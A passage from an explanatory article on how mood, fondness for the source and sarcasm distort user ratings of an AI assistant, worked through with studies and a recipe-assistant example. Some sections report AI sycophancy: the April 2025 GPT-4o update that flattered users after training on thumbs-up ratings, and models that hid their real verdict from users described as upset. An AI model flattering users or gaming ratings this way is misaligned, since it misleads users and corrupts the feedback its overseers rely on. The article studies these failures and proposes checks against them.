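With a typical mood shift of 1.5 points and a typical error of 1 point, the fraction is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. The estimated mood term is −2 × 0.69, or about −1.4, so the stew's corrected rating is 6.4. For someone steadier, whose mood typically shifts ratings by 0.5 points, the fraction is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, and the corrected rating is only 5.4.

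The next table shows how far the stew's rating would typically be from the one she would give in an ordinary mood with no random error.

| Typical mood shift | No correction | Removing the whole gap | Removing the shrunken gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 1.80 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 points | 1.12 | 1.41 | 1.10 |

For the steadier person, removing the whole gap is worse than doing nothing, because it adds the random error in the porridge rating to the stew rating. In both rows, shrinkage does at least slightly better than either alternative.

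This calculation treats her usual rating of 7 as exact. If the 7 is the average of only four earlier ratings from four different days, it also contains some error and some effect of her mood on those days. The fraction for the moodier person then falls from 0.69 to 0.55, and the correction falls from 1.4 points to 1.1.

The choice of anchor matters even more than the arithmetic. Porridge is a comfort food for many people, and the soup experiment suggests that stress may raise a comfort food's rating. If porridge's rating rose from 7 to 8 on a day when a new dish fell from 7 to 6, the assistant would wrongly infer a good mood and lower the new dish's rating further. A favourite is also a poor choice, because disappointment barely changed how much the hockey fans liked the better dessert. A middling dish is more sensitive to mood, and two different anchors are safer than one. The assistant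 also needs to check an anchor against ratings from ordinary days, because someone who eats porridge every morning may grow bored with it.

### Shifts that unrelated items share

An assistant without an anchor can check whether ratings of several unrelated items drop together. If the woman rates a soup, a podcast and a walking route two points below her usual level for each on the same day, the most likely cause is something about the day, whereas if only the soup's rating drops, the cause is probably the soup. Three items also give a more reliable estimate than one. With n items, the fraction becomes nτ² / (nτ² + σ²). For three items and the moodier person's figures, it is 0.87, so the estimated mood term is about −1.7.

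A fall in all three ratings doesn't prove that she was in a bad mood. If the same assistant made all three suggestions, a software update might have made them all worse. Her rating of something the assistant had no part in, such as her usual coffee, can help separate the two explanations.

Recommender systems have used shared daily shifts since 2009, when Koren first presented *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*. Adding daily shifts to a model that already allowed for gradual drift cut the typical prediction error from 0.9731 stars to 0.9605. Letting the drift follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line cut the error only to 0.9714, and made almost no difference once the model included daily shifts. The fitting procedure penalises large shifts, which pulls them towards zero much as the shrinkage formula does.

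The offset for one Tuesday can't be used to predict how a customer will feel next month. Koren uses it to isolate passing noise in old ratings so that lasting tastes are easier to estimate. He also looked for regular patterns, such as differences between weekdays and weekends, and found none that improved predictions significantly. Calendar patterns are therefore probably a poor substitute for knowing the person's mood.

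Koren's fuller model lets a customer's taste for different kinds of film vary from day to day, so it can represent a day on which the customer's ranking of two films changes. Together with the model's other adjustments for time, this cut the error from 0.8911 to 0.8799. Koren calls changes in taste the hardest to capture because they are spread over many characteristics of the films. An assistant with one user has far less data in which to find them.

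### Asking about mood, and asking again later

The most direct method is to ask the person how she feels. The assistant should ask before it shows her the item, as Noel and Dando did with the hockey fans. A dreadful dinner can cause a bad mood, so asking afterwards and correcting for her answer would remove part of the evidence that the dinner was dreadful.

However, asking about a person's mood can affect the rating. In *The effects of anxiety on taste perception*, Zushi, Perusquía-Hernández and Ayabe-Kanamura (2023) had 83 people taste coffee after a relaxing film of a train journey and again after a horror film. Before each tasting, half answered 20 questions about their anxiety and the other half answered 20 about their personality. Both groups rated sweetened coffee about 14 points less sweet on a 100-point scale after the horror film. Bitterness ratings increased only in the group asked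 about anxiety.

All the participants also rated how pleasant and how excited they felt on two quick scales, and doing that alone did not make the coffee taste more bitter after the horror film. This favours one quick question over a long questionnaire, though everyone watched the relaxing film first, so the order may have affected the results. The question's wording matters too. Kaneko and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers changed people's moods just by having them respond to statements such as "I feel great" or "I feel weak". Those who saw the positive statements then gave an almond dairy bar higher ratings. An assistant should use a neutral question and skip it on randomly chosen days to see whether asking changes her ratings.

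The assistant can also check a rating by asking for a second one on a calmer day. If the stew goes from 5 to 8 when she cooks it again, her mood or random error probably lowered the first rating. If it stays at 5, the assistant learns less, because she may never have liked the stew, or the bad evening may have spoiled it for her, as stress may have spoiled the Japanese soup. Suggesting familiar dishes on bad days and saving new ones for better days avoids this problem, which is easier than correcting it.

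### Mood in ratings of AI answers

Direct evidence about mood and ratings of AI answers is scarce. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters under strain favour emotionally validating answers, and they explain how training could magnify even a small effect. Developers usually train a language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If mood gives one answer an undeserved advantage of Δr in its score, ideal training multiplies the odds of that answer over the other answer by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Their earlier illustration had a Δr of 0.12. With an assumed λ of 0.1, the odds would rise by a factor of exp(1.2), or about 3.3.

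Their hypothesis predicts that raters' choices will drift during long sessions and after distressing material, most strongly for prompts about crisis, loneliness or loss. They say the hypothesis would be weaker if choices stayed stable after researchers accounted for the topic, the model version and the instructions. Developers could run a small version of this test for one user by comparing the answers she prefers early and late in long sessions. The topics would need to be similar, because people may save their emotional questions for the end.

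### When the assistant should keep the mood

So far, mood has been something to remove, but it can also change what a person wants. Suppose the woman also asks the assistant to comment on her own cooking. On ordinary days she chooses blunt comments over gentle ones 16 times out of 20. On bad days she chooses the gentle ones 8 times out of 10. Overall, she chooses blunt comments 18 times out of 30, or 60 percent, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the choices gives them a score advantage of about 0.4. Separate models give blunt comments an advantage of about 1.4 on ordinary days and gentle comments the same advantage on bad days. An assistant that followed the combined model would give blunt comments every time, even on bad days, when she usually prefers gentle ones.

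Her choice of gentle comments on bad days reflects a real preference that depends on context, like wanting soup in winter, and an assistant that corrected for mood would erase it. One such choice may be chance, but if she chooses gentle comments on most bad days, the assistant should offer them on the next one. If a bad day lowers all her ratings equally, the best suggestion for that day is the same whether she enjoyed things less or rated them more harshly, so the assistant doesn't need to know which. It should still correct those ratings before comparing them with ratings from other days.

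Bad days are fairly rare, so an assistant can't learn a separate bad-day score for every dish. If one dinner in five falls on a bad day, only about ten of 50 ratings come from bad days. The assistant can more realistically learn how mood affects her reactions to broad types, such as familiar and new dishes or gentle and blunt comments. It can also ask her on a calm day whether she would like gentler comments after a bad day.

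Telling a language model about a user's mood can make it more sycophantic. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers compared each model's independent judgment of a post with what it told the user. Models sometimes judged that the user was in the wrong but told them they weren't, and all seven did so more often when their instructions mentioned the user's emotional state. The states included joy and optimism as well as sadness and anger. On posts that stated unpopular opinions, models that strongly disagreed rarely switched to agreement but tended to move to a neutral position, especially when the user's mood was negative.

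A user who wants gentler comments has asked for a change of tone, but these models changed their verdicts. An assistant could also use the researchers' comparison as a safeguard. It would first judge the woman's roast chicken recipe without any information about her mood, then write its comments with that information, and check that the verdict is the same in both. If the chicken needs another 20 minutes, the assistant has to tell her so even on a bad day, though it can do so kindly.

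## When a rating reflects the relationship with its source

A bad mood can change a person's ratings no matter who supplied the food, but the relationship term r(s) depends on the source. The woman with the recipe assistant adds a point to her sister's recipes out of kindness. It is less clear whether she would do the same for the assistant, because experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people are polite to machines.

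### Politeness to computers

People rate an interviewer's performance more kindly when the interviewer asks them about it than when a third party does. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether the same is true of computers. Thirty people did a task on a text-based computer and then rated its performance on that computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings, which also varied less from person to person, as one would expect if they were being polite. A second study of 30 people found the same pattern with computers that used a voice.

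*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the text-based experiment from the early 1990s. The computer showed participants 20 facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching, so that they knew which answer would be polite. It never called itself "I" and had no face or voice. Participants then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly".

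In the original experiment, the average score was 5.6 when the same computer asked and 4.5 when a different one did, a difference of roughly one and a half standard deviations, with only about ten people in each group. Heyselaar tested 132 people, and the average was 5.7 in both cases. That result is consistent with a difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation, so people may still be slightly polite to desktop computers, but much less polite than the original experiment suggested.

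Heyselaar thinks people treat a technology socially only while it is new to them. Participants may also have assumed that the two computers shared data. If so, they could have answered politely on both, and the comparison would not have shown it.

Results for other devices are mixed. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* (Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff, 2002), 25 people who tried handheld computers were more critical when the device was present than when it was absent. In *Media Equation Revisited*, 63 people talked for ten minutes with Max, an animated character. They gave better ratings when Max asked the questions than when they filled in a paper questionnaire while facing Max.

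Schneider (2022), in *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, had 100 students rate an Amazon Echo smart speaker, first aloud to the speaker and then on a separate computer. They rated it higher when the speaker asked. But everyone answered the speaker first, so the order may have affected the ratings, and so may saying a number aloud rather than clicking on one.

The speaker's politeness also affected its ratings. After the same set of questions, it thanked some students and told others that their answers were unusable because they had mumbled or made no sense. The students it blamed rated it 0.9 points less friendly on a seven-point scale and about 0.5 points less competent, although the difference in competence fell just short of statistical significance.

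None of these experiments used a chatbot built on a large language model. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will treat such chatbots socially, because the chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. That is plausible. A direct test would compare ratings people give inside a chat with ratings they give on a neutral form.

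People probably go easier on other people than on machines. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants made more effort to appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that people rated their conversations with a chatbot as more emotionally supportive when they thought it was a person. So the woman probably gives the assistant a smaller bonus than she gives her sister, but an assistant would have to measure it.

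### Choosing the interviewer's product

Bias towards the source can hide a visible fault. For *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, 250 of them auto rickshaw drivers and 200 of them students at an elite scientific institute. In the first experiment, 200 of the men watched the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. The interviewer said that one phone used "my new player" and asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same.

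The interviewer's video was preferred by 103 men and the other by 41, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1, while 56 saw no difference. The bias was largest when a foreign interviewer questioned rickshaw drivers through a translator. Thirty-five of those drivers chose the interviewer's video and seven chose the other, a ratio of 5 to 1. When a local interviewer questioned drivers alone, the split was 19 to 9. The difference between the ratios could be chance (p = 0.13). The local interviewer also served as the translator, so the larger bias might come from the foreigner's status or from having two interviewers present.

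In the second experiment, one video was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. Some participants heard nothing linking the interviewer to either video, while others heard that the worse one used the interviewer's player.

| Participants and interviewer | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, no connection mentioned | 4 | 38 | 8 |
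| Drivers, local interviewer's player | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers, foreign interviewer's player | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, no connection mentioned | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, foreign interviewer's player | 10 | 38 | 2 |

The 27 to 19 split is not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that drivers came to prefer the worse video. But the rise from 4 to 27 is far too large to be due to chance. A researcher who had only the foreign interviewer's results could not have told which video was better.

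Politeness may not be the whole explanation. One student who had watched two identical videos praised the interviewer's for its frame rate and lack of blur, and Dell and colleagues concluded that many participants sincerely believed what they said. If so, the source changed what people saw, as a price tag can change how much people enjoy a wine. Part of the effect then belongs in the rating equation as liking, u, and only the remainder as r(s).

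The word "new" in the script is another complication, because people may favour a product for being new as well as for being the interviewer's. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) tested novelty separately in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*. Forty-eight people tried pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". In the pair with the strongest effect, 77 percent preferred the "new" one.

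The "new" label also raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1 percent. For the chatbots, ratings depended on which one a person preferred, and people rated their favourite up to 11.6 percent higher than the other, identical one. Some of that gap may be real, since a chatbot can give a better answer in one conversation than in the next. Still, developers who announce an improved assistant and then ask users whether it has improved should expect some to say yes even if nothing has changed.

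### Liking and wanting over four weeks

An assistant may talk to its user for months, whereas labels and interviewers act on a single judgment. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how much the model tried to form a relationship with the user, from being cold and formal to joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have had experiences and taking a personal interest in the user.

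They controlled this with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity. Adding more made the model more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it made the model more distant. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working when a user asked the model to change its manner. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths from −1 to +1, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

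Participants rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every week. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month. All scales ran from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Advantage of relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) |
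| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Relying on the model | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the distant ones rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people finding the distant versions more engaging over time. Helpfulness ratings did not change in this way.

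Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from psychology between liking something and wanting it, meaning being driven to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a person can keep wanting something while enjoying it less, as some people do with gambling. In the trial, sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with relationship-seeking models, even as those models became less engaging. But not every sign of attachment grew, since people felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the relationship-seeking models.

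Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the model and a paid task. But loss of pay can't easily explain why the increase was larger for relationship-seeking models, because everyone earned the same hourly rate.

The researchers also let participants say goodbye to the model at the end, which took extra time. The 44 percent who did had reported much more sadness than the others. But overall, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

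Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking models led to about one extra person with this pattern for every 23 users. These extra cases are better evidence than the 23 percent, because everyone's ratings contain error and some people would show the pattern by chance under any model.

The effect of warmth also peaked at a moderate strength. People found the model most engaging at +0.5 and liked it less at +1. If an assistant compared a cold style with a moderately warm one and concluded that its user wanted as much warmth as possible, it would end up warmer than the user liked.

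Among people whose model had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points out of 100 higher on how much it seemed to remember than the others did. So if the woman says the assistant "really knows" her tastes, she may be responding to its friendly tone, and the assistant should check whether it predicts her choices any better than before.

### Testing for a relationship effect

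These experiments suggest five tests that an assistant's developers could run with one user. Each test compares two judgments that should differ only in the relationship term.

Having someone else ask for some of the ratings could show how much the woman's relationship with the assistant affects them. Suppose the dishes are split at random, and she rates half in the chat and half on a plain form from an independent survey service. If her ratings average 7.5 in the chat and 6.5 on the form, she is probably adding about a point when the assistant asks. Measuring this difference takes many dinners. If random error has a standard deviation of 1 point and her liking for dishes has one of 1.5, a single rating has a variance of 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. With 20 ratings of each kind, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 3.25/20), or 0.57 points, so a one-point difference would be less than two standard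 errors from zero. The comparison also misses any fondness that affects her answers on the form, and any politeness that remains because she thinks the assistant will read them.

The developers could also hide the source or swap it. With her permission, the assistant could show some recipes without saying whether it wrote them or took them from a cookbook. For the same recipe on comparable occasions, the expected difference between labels is

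y(labelled "assistant") − y(labelled "cookbook") = r(assistant) − r(cookbook).

This gives only the difference between two relationship terms. If she adds a point for the assistant and a point for her favourite cookbook author, the result is zero. She may also recognise the assistant's style without a label. And if a label changes how much she enjoys the meal, the formula wrongly includes that change in r(s).

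The assistant could adapt a placebo pair by showing her two identical copies of a recipe and describing one as its own version. Making one copy deliberately worse, perhaps with a confusing layout, would show how large a fault the relationship can outweigh. This second comparison needs a baseline without labels, because she may not notice the fault, just as 8 of the 50 drivers saw no difference between the good video and the bad one. The fault should also be harmless, unlike a wrong cooking time for chicken.

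A bias measured with identical items may differ in size when the items are unequal. Among drivers questioned by the foreign interviewer, the interviewer's player had a Bradley-Terry advantage of ln(35/7), or 1.61, when the videos were identical. In the second experiment, the score gap went from 2.25 in favour of the better video to 0.35 in favour of the worse one, a shift of 2.60. The counts are too small to show that the underlying biases differ, but a developer shouldn't assume that subtracting 1.61 would correct the scores in the second experiment.

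Asking about usefulness separately from warmth is easier, since it needs only a second question. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions got higher ratings for likeability but not for helpfulness, which suggests that users can separate the two to some extent. But a helpfulness rating is still an opinion, and a user may count agreement as help. On standard tests, the same steering vector made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with users regardless of the facts.

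High ratings can also hide the effect of warmth. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, politeness raised ratings of a mobile robot but not of a robotic arm that people already rated highly. If the woman gives nearly everything a 9, finding no difference in her ratings is weak evidence that warmth doesn't affect them.

Finally, developers can compare her ratings with what she does later. Suppose she gives an average of 8 to dishes from both the assistant and a cookbook, but cooks half of the cookbook's dishes again and only a fifth of the assistant's. She may be rating the assistant's dishes somewhat generously to be kind, or her ratings may be accurate but the dishes take two hours to make. Cooking a dish again is better evidence than opening the app again, because someone can return to an assistant out of attachment while enjoying its recipes less.

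### When a system learns to raise its ratings

If the woman added the same bonus to every answer from the assistant, the bonus wouldn't affect which answer the assistant learned to give. Suppose she has overcooked some pasta and asks what went wrong. Without the bonus, she would rate a candid reply 7 and a vague one 6. If she adds 1.5 points to each out of fondness, the ratings become 8.5 and 7.5, and the candid reply is still rated higher. The assistant would overestimate how good its answers are but rank them correctly.

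The bonus can change which reply she rates higher if some replies earn a larger bonus than others. If the vague reply also flatters her cooking and only flattery earns the 1.5 points, it scores 7.5 and the candid reply scores 7. A system trained to maximise her ratings will then learn to flatter her, although she would learn more about pasta from the candid reply.

An example of this is the update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

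Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually meant something had gone wrong, but the changes weakened the influence of the model's primary reward signal. This is the company's own diagnosis, not the result of a controlled experiment, though it fits the arithmetic of the pasta example.

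The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users rated it well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups. If users reward flattery, their ratings can't show that a model flatters too much, so someone has to look for flattery directly.

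OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports part of that plan. Ratings from a single conversation, the kind developers usually collect, would have overstated the lasting appeal of relationship-seeking models by 7 points. But those models still had a 4-point advantage after 20 sessions. And a company that measured long-term satisfaction by how often people came back could end up rewarding attachment.

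Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a steering strength of about 0.3, slightly below the level that users found most engaging. Training on users' immediate reactions could explain this pattern, but companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

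The trial suggests that friendliness can come with sycophancy. The average score on the researchers' sycophancy tests rose from 37 percent at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5. Those settings are more extreme than any the participants used over the four weeks, and steering a model is different from training it on ratings. Still, a developer who rewards warmth should check whether the model has also become more willing to agree with false claims.

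### When warmth is part of the quality

For someone who wants company, warmth makes a reply better, so it would be a mistake to treat all warmth as a distortion. Her pleasure in it belongs in u(x, t), and an assistant that subtracted it would serve her worse. In Kirk and colleagues' survey before the trial, 33 percent of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Kirk and colleagues also cite research linking AI companionship to better mood and less loneliness.

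The trial only modestly supports this view. People felt better immediately after talking to relationship-seeking models than after talking to distant ones, by 2.5 points out of 100, but that benefit shrank over the month. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics.

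But the participants were a cross-section of UK adults, and the researchers assigned their topics and models. An average effect of zero for that group doesn't rule out a benefit for lonely people who seek out a companion. A pleasure can also be worth having without improving someone's health.

A harder problem is that using chatbots may change what people want from them. After several weeks of use, participants in *Tailored to you* found it more acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from chatbots. They may have discovered something valuable or become used to the idea. Memory of earlier conversations doesn't seem to have caused the change, since participants whose chatbot had this memory ended up slightly less accepting of seeking care from chatbots than the control group.

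A recipe assistant can avoid much of the difficulty by scoring the conversation and the food separately. Suppose a woman who lives alone chats with the assistant while she cooks and gives the evening a 9. If she says the company was lovely but the stew was dull, the assistant should keep chatting and suggest a different stew.

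## Working out what a sarcastic remark says about quality

People often react to an assistant's work with a remark instead of a score. To learn from the remark, the assistant first has to work out what opinion of the result, if any, the remark expresses.

### Complaints, teasing and jokes

*Let's talk (ironically) about the weather* (Kao and Goodman, 2015) defines verbal irony as a remark that seems positive but is meant negatively, or the reverse. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) calls an ironic remark sarcastic when it criticises the person it addresses, though many researchers use "irony" and "sarcasm" interchangeably.

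Irony is common among people who know each other. Gibbs (2000), in *Irony in talk among friends*, recorded 62 ten-minute conversations between students and their friends and found some form of irony in 8 percent of turns. His five types include sarcasm and jocularity, or humorous teasing.

A recipe assistant might meet remarks like these:

| Remark | What the woman means | What it shows about the dish |
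|---|---|---|
| "Wonderful, lentils again." | A complaint in the form of praise | She didn't want lentils tonight |
| "Terrible. I only had three helpings." | Praise in the form of a complaint | She loved it |
| "Best soup I've ever had, you monster." | Praise, with affectionate teasing | She loved it |
| "The cat has applied for your job." | A joke | Nothing |

The first two remarks mean the opposite of the verdict they state. The third teases the assistant, but its stated verdict is sincere, so an assistant that reversed every mocking remark would misread it. Complaints phrased as praise are the most common kind of irony. *The roles of social status information in irony comprehension* explains that people usually hope for good things, so they have more occasion to mock a disappointment than a pleasant surprise.

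The assistant also has to work out what a complaint is about, since the remark about lentils may reflect only temporary boredom.

### How a listener recovers the meaning

The rational speech act framework is a family of mathematical models in which a listener understands a remark by reasoning about why the speaker chose it. The basic version starts with an imagined listener who takes every remark literally, and a speaker who picks the remark that would best inform that listener. The real listener assumes the speaker chose her remark this way and infers what she probably meant.

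This version can't explain irony because it gives zero probability to any meaning the literal listener would rule out, as Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues prove in *(RSA)^2* (2025). If someone looks at a blizzard and says "the weather is amazing", the model infers that she thinks it is amazing.

Kao and Goodman solved this by letting the speaker convey her feelings instead of the facts. Their listener reasons about three unknowns: the state of the world, the speaker's feelings about it, and which of these she means to convey. Feelings have two dimensions, valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). The listener's calculation is

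P(state, feelings | remark) ∝ P(state) × P(feelings | state) × Σ P(topic) × P(remark | state, feelings, topic),

where the sum runs over the topics she might want to convey: the state, the valence or the arousal.

In a simplified example, the woman's dinner is either very good or very bad, she feels strongly about it either way, and she says either "wonderful" or "awful".

1. If she wants to convey how good the dinner was, or whether she is pleased, she has to choose the literally correct word, because the other one would mislead a literal listener.
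2. If she wants to convey only that she feels strongly, either word will do, so she uses each half the time.
3. Suppose she wants to convey only the strength of her feelings 40 percent of the time, which is the share that best fitted Kao and Goodman's data. She then says "wonderful" after 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 percent of good dinners and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of bad ones.
4. The listener combines these figures with what it already expected. If this is the third lentil dinner of the week and the listener was 95 percent sure she would hate it, the chance that it was bad is 0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), or 83 percent. If the listener was 90 percent sure she would love the dinner, the chance is only 3 percent.

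A literal reader would put the chance at zero in both cases. Arousal is essential for recognizing the sarcasm. When Kao and Goodman's model included only valence, it interpreted "the weather is terrible" literally on a beautiful day, because a speaker who wanted to convey pleasure would have had no reason to say it.

The speaker and listener also have to share the expectations. The woman can be sarcastic about the third lentil dinner because she assumes the assistant remembers the first two. If it has no record of them, it has no reason to doubt that she means the remark literally.

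To test the model, Kao and Goodman showed 59 people pictures of the weather outside a window. A character called the weather terrible, bad, ok, good or amazing, and participants judged what she really thought of it. A literal reading of her words correlated with their judgments at 0.38. Predictions from the picture alone correlated at 0.79, and the full model's predictions at 0.86, close to the maximum of about 0.90 that noise in the judgments allowed.

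These figures exaggerate how badly a literal reader would do in ordinary conversation. The researchers chose the character's adjective at random, so it contradicted the weather much more often than a real speaker's would. Participants could also see the weather being described, but an assistant can't check how the user's dinner tasted.

*World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) treats a remark as sarcastic if its literal verdict is positive and the verdict expected in that situation is negative, or the reverse. The system estimates the expected verdict from general social norms, which would be risky with a single user. If the woman loves liver but the norm is to dislike it, the system could mistake her sincere "wonderful, liver" for a complaint.

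### Learning one user's habits

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues replace the speaker's motives with a hidden strategy, such as "literal" or "ironic". The listener works out what the remark would mean under each strategy and weights each meaning by the probability of that strategy. This suits an assistant because it needs to know how often its user is ironic, but not why.

Suppose 40 percent of an assistant's results are bad, and a user says "wonderful" after 30 percent of the good results and 10 percent of the bad ones. Of every 100 results, 60 are good and earn 18 "wonderfuls", while 40 are bad and earn 4. The chance that a result was bad, given that the user called it wonderful, is

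0.4 × 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.04 / 0.22 ≈ 18 percent.

The table compares this user with two others.

| User | Says "wonderful" after good results | Says "wonderful" after bad results | "Wonderfuls" per 100 results | Chance that a "wonderful" result was bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sincere | 30% | 10% | 22 | 18% |
| Says it regardless | 30% | 30% | 30 | 40% |
| Mostly sarcastic | 10% | 40% | 22 | 73% |

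For the second user, the chance stays at 40 percent after the remark, so "wonderful" gives no information about quality. For the third, the word lowers the chance below 40 percent.

The first and third users both say "wonderful" 22 times per 100 results, so an assistant could not tell them apart just by counting the word. It has to learn each user's habits, which requires some results whose quality it knows from something other than the sarcastic remark. For example, it might discover that it left the baking powder out of a cake recipe, or the user might give a plain answer when it asks.

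It would learn slowly from known failures alone. If the user said "wonderful" after one of ten known failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, a range too wide to tell the first user from the second. Hearing it after four of 40 would narrow the range to about 3 to 24 percent, but few users would put up with 40 known failures.

A quicker method is to check a random sample of the "wonderfuls" and count how many followed bad results. But that share depends on how good the assistant is. If the mostly sincere user kept the same habits but only 10 percent of results were bad, the chance that a result called "wonderful" was bad would fall from 18 percent to under 4 percent. The user's habits can change too, perhaps with mood.

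Studies of online comments support learning from a person's record. Kolchinski and Potts (2018), in *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection*, used comments from Reddit, where some writers mark their sarcasm with the tag "/s". They gave a detection model counts of each writer's earlier sarcastic and non-sarcastic comments. On sets with equal numbers of sarcastic and non-sarcastic comments, this raised the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed sarcasm and false alarms, from 74.3 to 77.6 in a politics forum and from 64.3 to 69.1 in a general one.

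In those forums, a more elaborate profile of each writer helped less than the two counts did. Across the whole site, the elaborate profile did slightly better than no profile, and the two counts did slightly worse than no profile. Kolchinski and Potts suggest using simple profiles for writers with little data and richer ones as data accumulates. Human listeners also use what they know about a speaker. *Don't Get Me Wrong* cites brain recordings in which knowing a speaker's style immediately affected how listeners processed that speaker's irony.

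A detector trained on other people's sarcasm may not work well on a new user's. Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, trained and tested older language models on six collections of online text. One model scored 0.78 when its training and test data both came from Oprea and Magdy's collection, but between 0.35 and 0.60 when only one of them did.

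### What the writer meant and what readers perceive

Researchers have usually asked people other than the writer to label remarks as sarcastic, and those people can be wrong. Oprea and Magdy instead asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three sincere tweets they had already posted. The users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it sincerely. After quality checks, the collection contained 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others.

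Three outsiders then judged each tweet in part of the collection, and the majority decided the label. The majority missed 30 percent of the tweets that the writers had meant sarcastically, and 45 percent of the tweets it labelled sarcastic were sincere. In one sarcastic tweet, the writer thanked an author for being so entertaining at a book signing. A stranger couldn't have known that the author had accused the writer, in front of the audience, of lying.

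Automatic detectors of the time scored up to 0.874 on earlier collections but no higher than 0.364 on this one. One reason may be that the earlier collections contained more obvious sarcasm, such as tweets with a sarcasm hashtag.

An assistant needs to know what its user meant, so labels from hired annotators are a poor substitute for asking her. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) found that a writer's history helped predict when the writer intended sarcasm but not when outsiders perceived it. So a developer who tests an assistant's knowledge of its user against outsiders' labels might wrongly conclude that the knowledge is useless.

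### How well language models read sarcasm

Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Sarc7*, tested whether models could tell kinds of sarcasm apart. They sorted 690 lines of dialogue into seven types, plus "not sarcasm":

- Self-deprecating sarcasm mocks the speaker.
- Brooding sarcasm hides frustration behind politeness.
- Deadpan sarcasm is flat and emotionless.
- Polite sarcasm pays insincere compliments.
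- Obnoxious sarcasm is rude to someone else.
- Raging sarcasm exaggerates to express anger.
- Manic sarcasm is wildly overenthusiastic.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate of five models, chose the right label 57 percent of the time when it reasoned step by step. Most of that success came from sincere lines, 91 percent of which it labelled correctly. It recognised only 6 percent of brooding lines, the type closest to "wonderful, lentils again". In uncertain cases, the models tended to answer "not sarcasm" or "deadpan". Prompting Claude to compare the remark's emotion with the situation's improved its accuracy on most types but lowered it to 66 percent on sincere lines.

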